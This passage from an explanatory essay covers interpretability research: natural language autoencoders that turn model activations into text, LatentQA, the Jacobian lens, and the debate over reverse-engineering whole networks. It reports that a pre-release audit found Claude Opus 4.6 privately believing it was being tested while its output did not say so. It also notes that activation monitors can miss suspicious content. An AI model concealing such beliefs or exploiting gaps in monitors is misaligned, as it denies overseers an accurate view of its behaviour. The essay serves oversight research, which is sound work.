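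Urgency played a larger part in Anthropic's move away from full decomposition in December 2026. Lindsey writes that the team increasingly needs interpretability to investigate misbehaviour after it occurs and to catch it during training and use. Newer models also solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading what they write becomes a weaker safeguard. These needs concern oversight, and neither announcement shows that the microscope proposal is impossible.

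### Translating activations into text

Anthropic now uses tools that produce sentences instead of latents. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one that consists of two copies of the model under study. One copy receives an activation and writes a description of it, and the other reconstructs the activation from that description alone. Training rewards both copies for making the reconstruction close to the original.

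Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* explains why the second copy is necessary. Nobody knows what an activation really encodes, so nobody can check a description of it directly. Instead, the method measures how accurately the activation can be rebuilt from the description. The method is an SAE with a paragraph of text in place of a list of latents, and its unexplained part is likewise whatever the rebuilt activation gets wrong.

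Text has a big advantage over a dictionary because a description can name a specific San Francisco coffee shop, while a dictionary needs a latent for it, or several that jointly pick it out. In principle, this makes rare knowledge less of a problem. But training still rewards average reconstruction, so a detail that hardly changes the activation adds hardly any reward, however important it may be to a reader.

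The descriptions can also be wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that nothing in the training explicitly rewards faithfulness to the model. Suppose a description reads "a question about antibiotics, asked by a nurse", but the person asking is a patient. If the second copy ignores the last phrase, the reconstruction is just as good and the error remains. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a forum post critical of the new approach, warns of this and adds that nobody can trace which part of an activation led to which part of the description.

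Even so, the descriptions became more informative during training in all three Claude models tested. Anthropic used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release, and it revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but its output didn't mention this. The researchers supported these findings with independent methods. A method that is sometimes wrong can still be useful in an audit, because people check the leads it provides. According to Lindsey, monitors based on such tools already run in production, but they are not yet reliable enough to be the primary line of defence. An activation can contain something suspicious that its description doesn't mention.

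In *LatentQA*, a language model learns to answer open-ended questions about another model's activations. This suits people who know what to ask, whereas an autoencoder's descriptions can reveal something nobody asked about. Anthropic has refined the Jacobian lens, which lists words that an activation makes more likely. The new version groups similar activations, discards the groups that give poor results, and finds the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably.

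All these tools express what they find in existing words. For a concept that has no name, they can give only a long or approximate description. Researchers could also collect the activations that received similar descriptions and teach the concept with examples, as in the AlphaZero study.

### Who still wants the whole network

The two laboratories' change of direction didn't settle the matter for the rest of the field. Shallow Review (2025), a survey of that year's research, estimated that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers worked on pragmatic interpretability and 100 to 200 on the more ambitious work covered on its *Reverse engineering* page. In April 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, still hoped for something like an MRI scan for AI within 5 to 10 years. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) mentions this hope but argues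 that years of work have failed to explain how AI systems behave because the approach rests on a mistaken assumption.

Some researchers defend the ambitious goal by appealing to the history of science. One commenter on the DeepMind post argued that nobody can plan the most important breakthroughs by working backwards from an application, and that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be good for. The DeepMind researchers agree that some of the field should follow its curiosity, but they think too many people already do, since most researchers enjoy that kind of work. The two sides disagree about how to divide people's time, and evidence about reconstruction error can't settle that.

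Cammarata makes the stronger claim that the goal is within reach and that researchers can already understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. If that is right, it would especially help with the sampling problem, because researchers have a complete list of a network's neurons and can sample from all of them at random. If 300 randomly drawn neurons all had correct descriptions, researchers could put a bound of about 1 percent on the share of wrong descriptions in the entire network, which they can't do with a sample from a learned dictionary.

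If one percent of a model's million neurons are unexplained, 10,000 remain to be explained. Even correct descriptions of every neuron would not be a list of the model's knowledge, because a fact can depend on many neurons acting together. To show that an extraction is complete, researchers would also have to check combinations of neurons, and there are far too many of those to list or sample.
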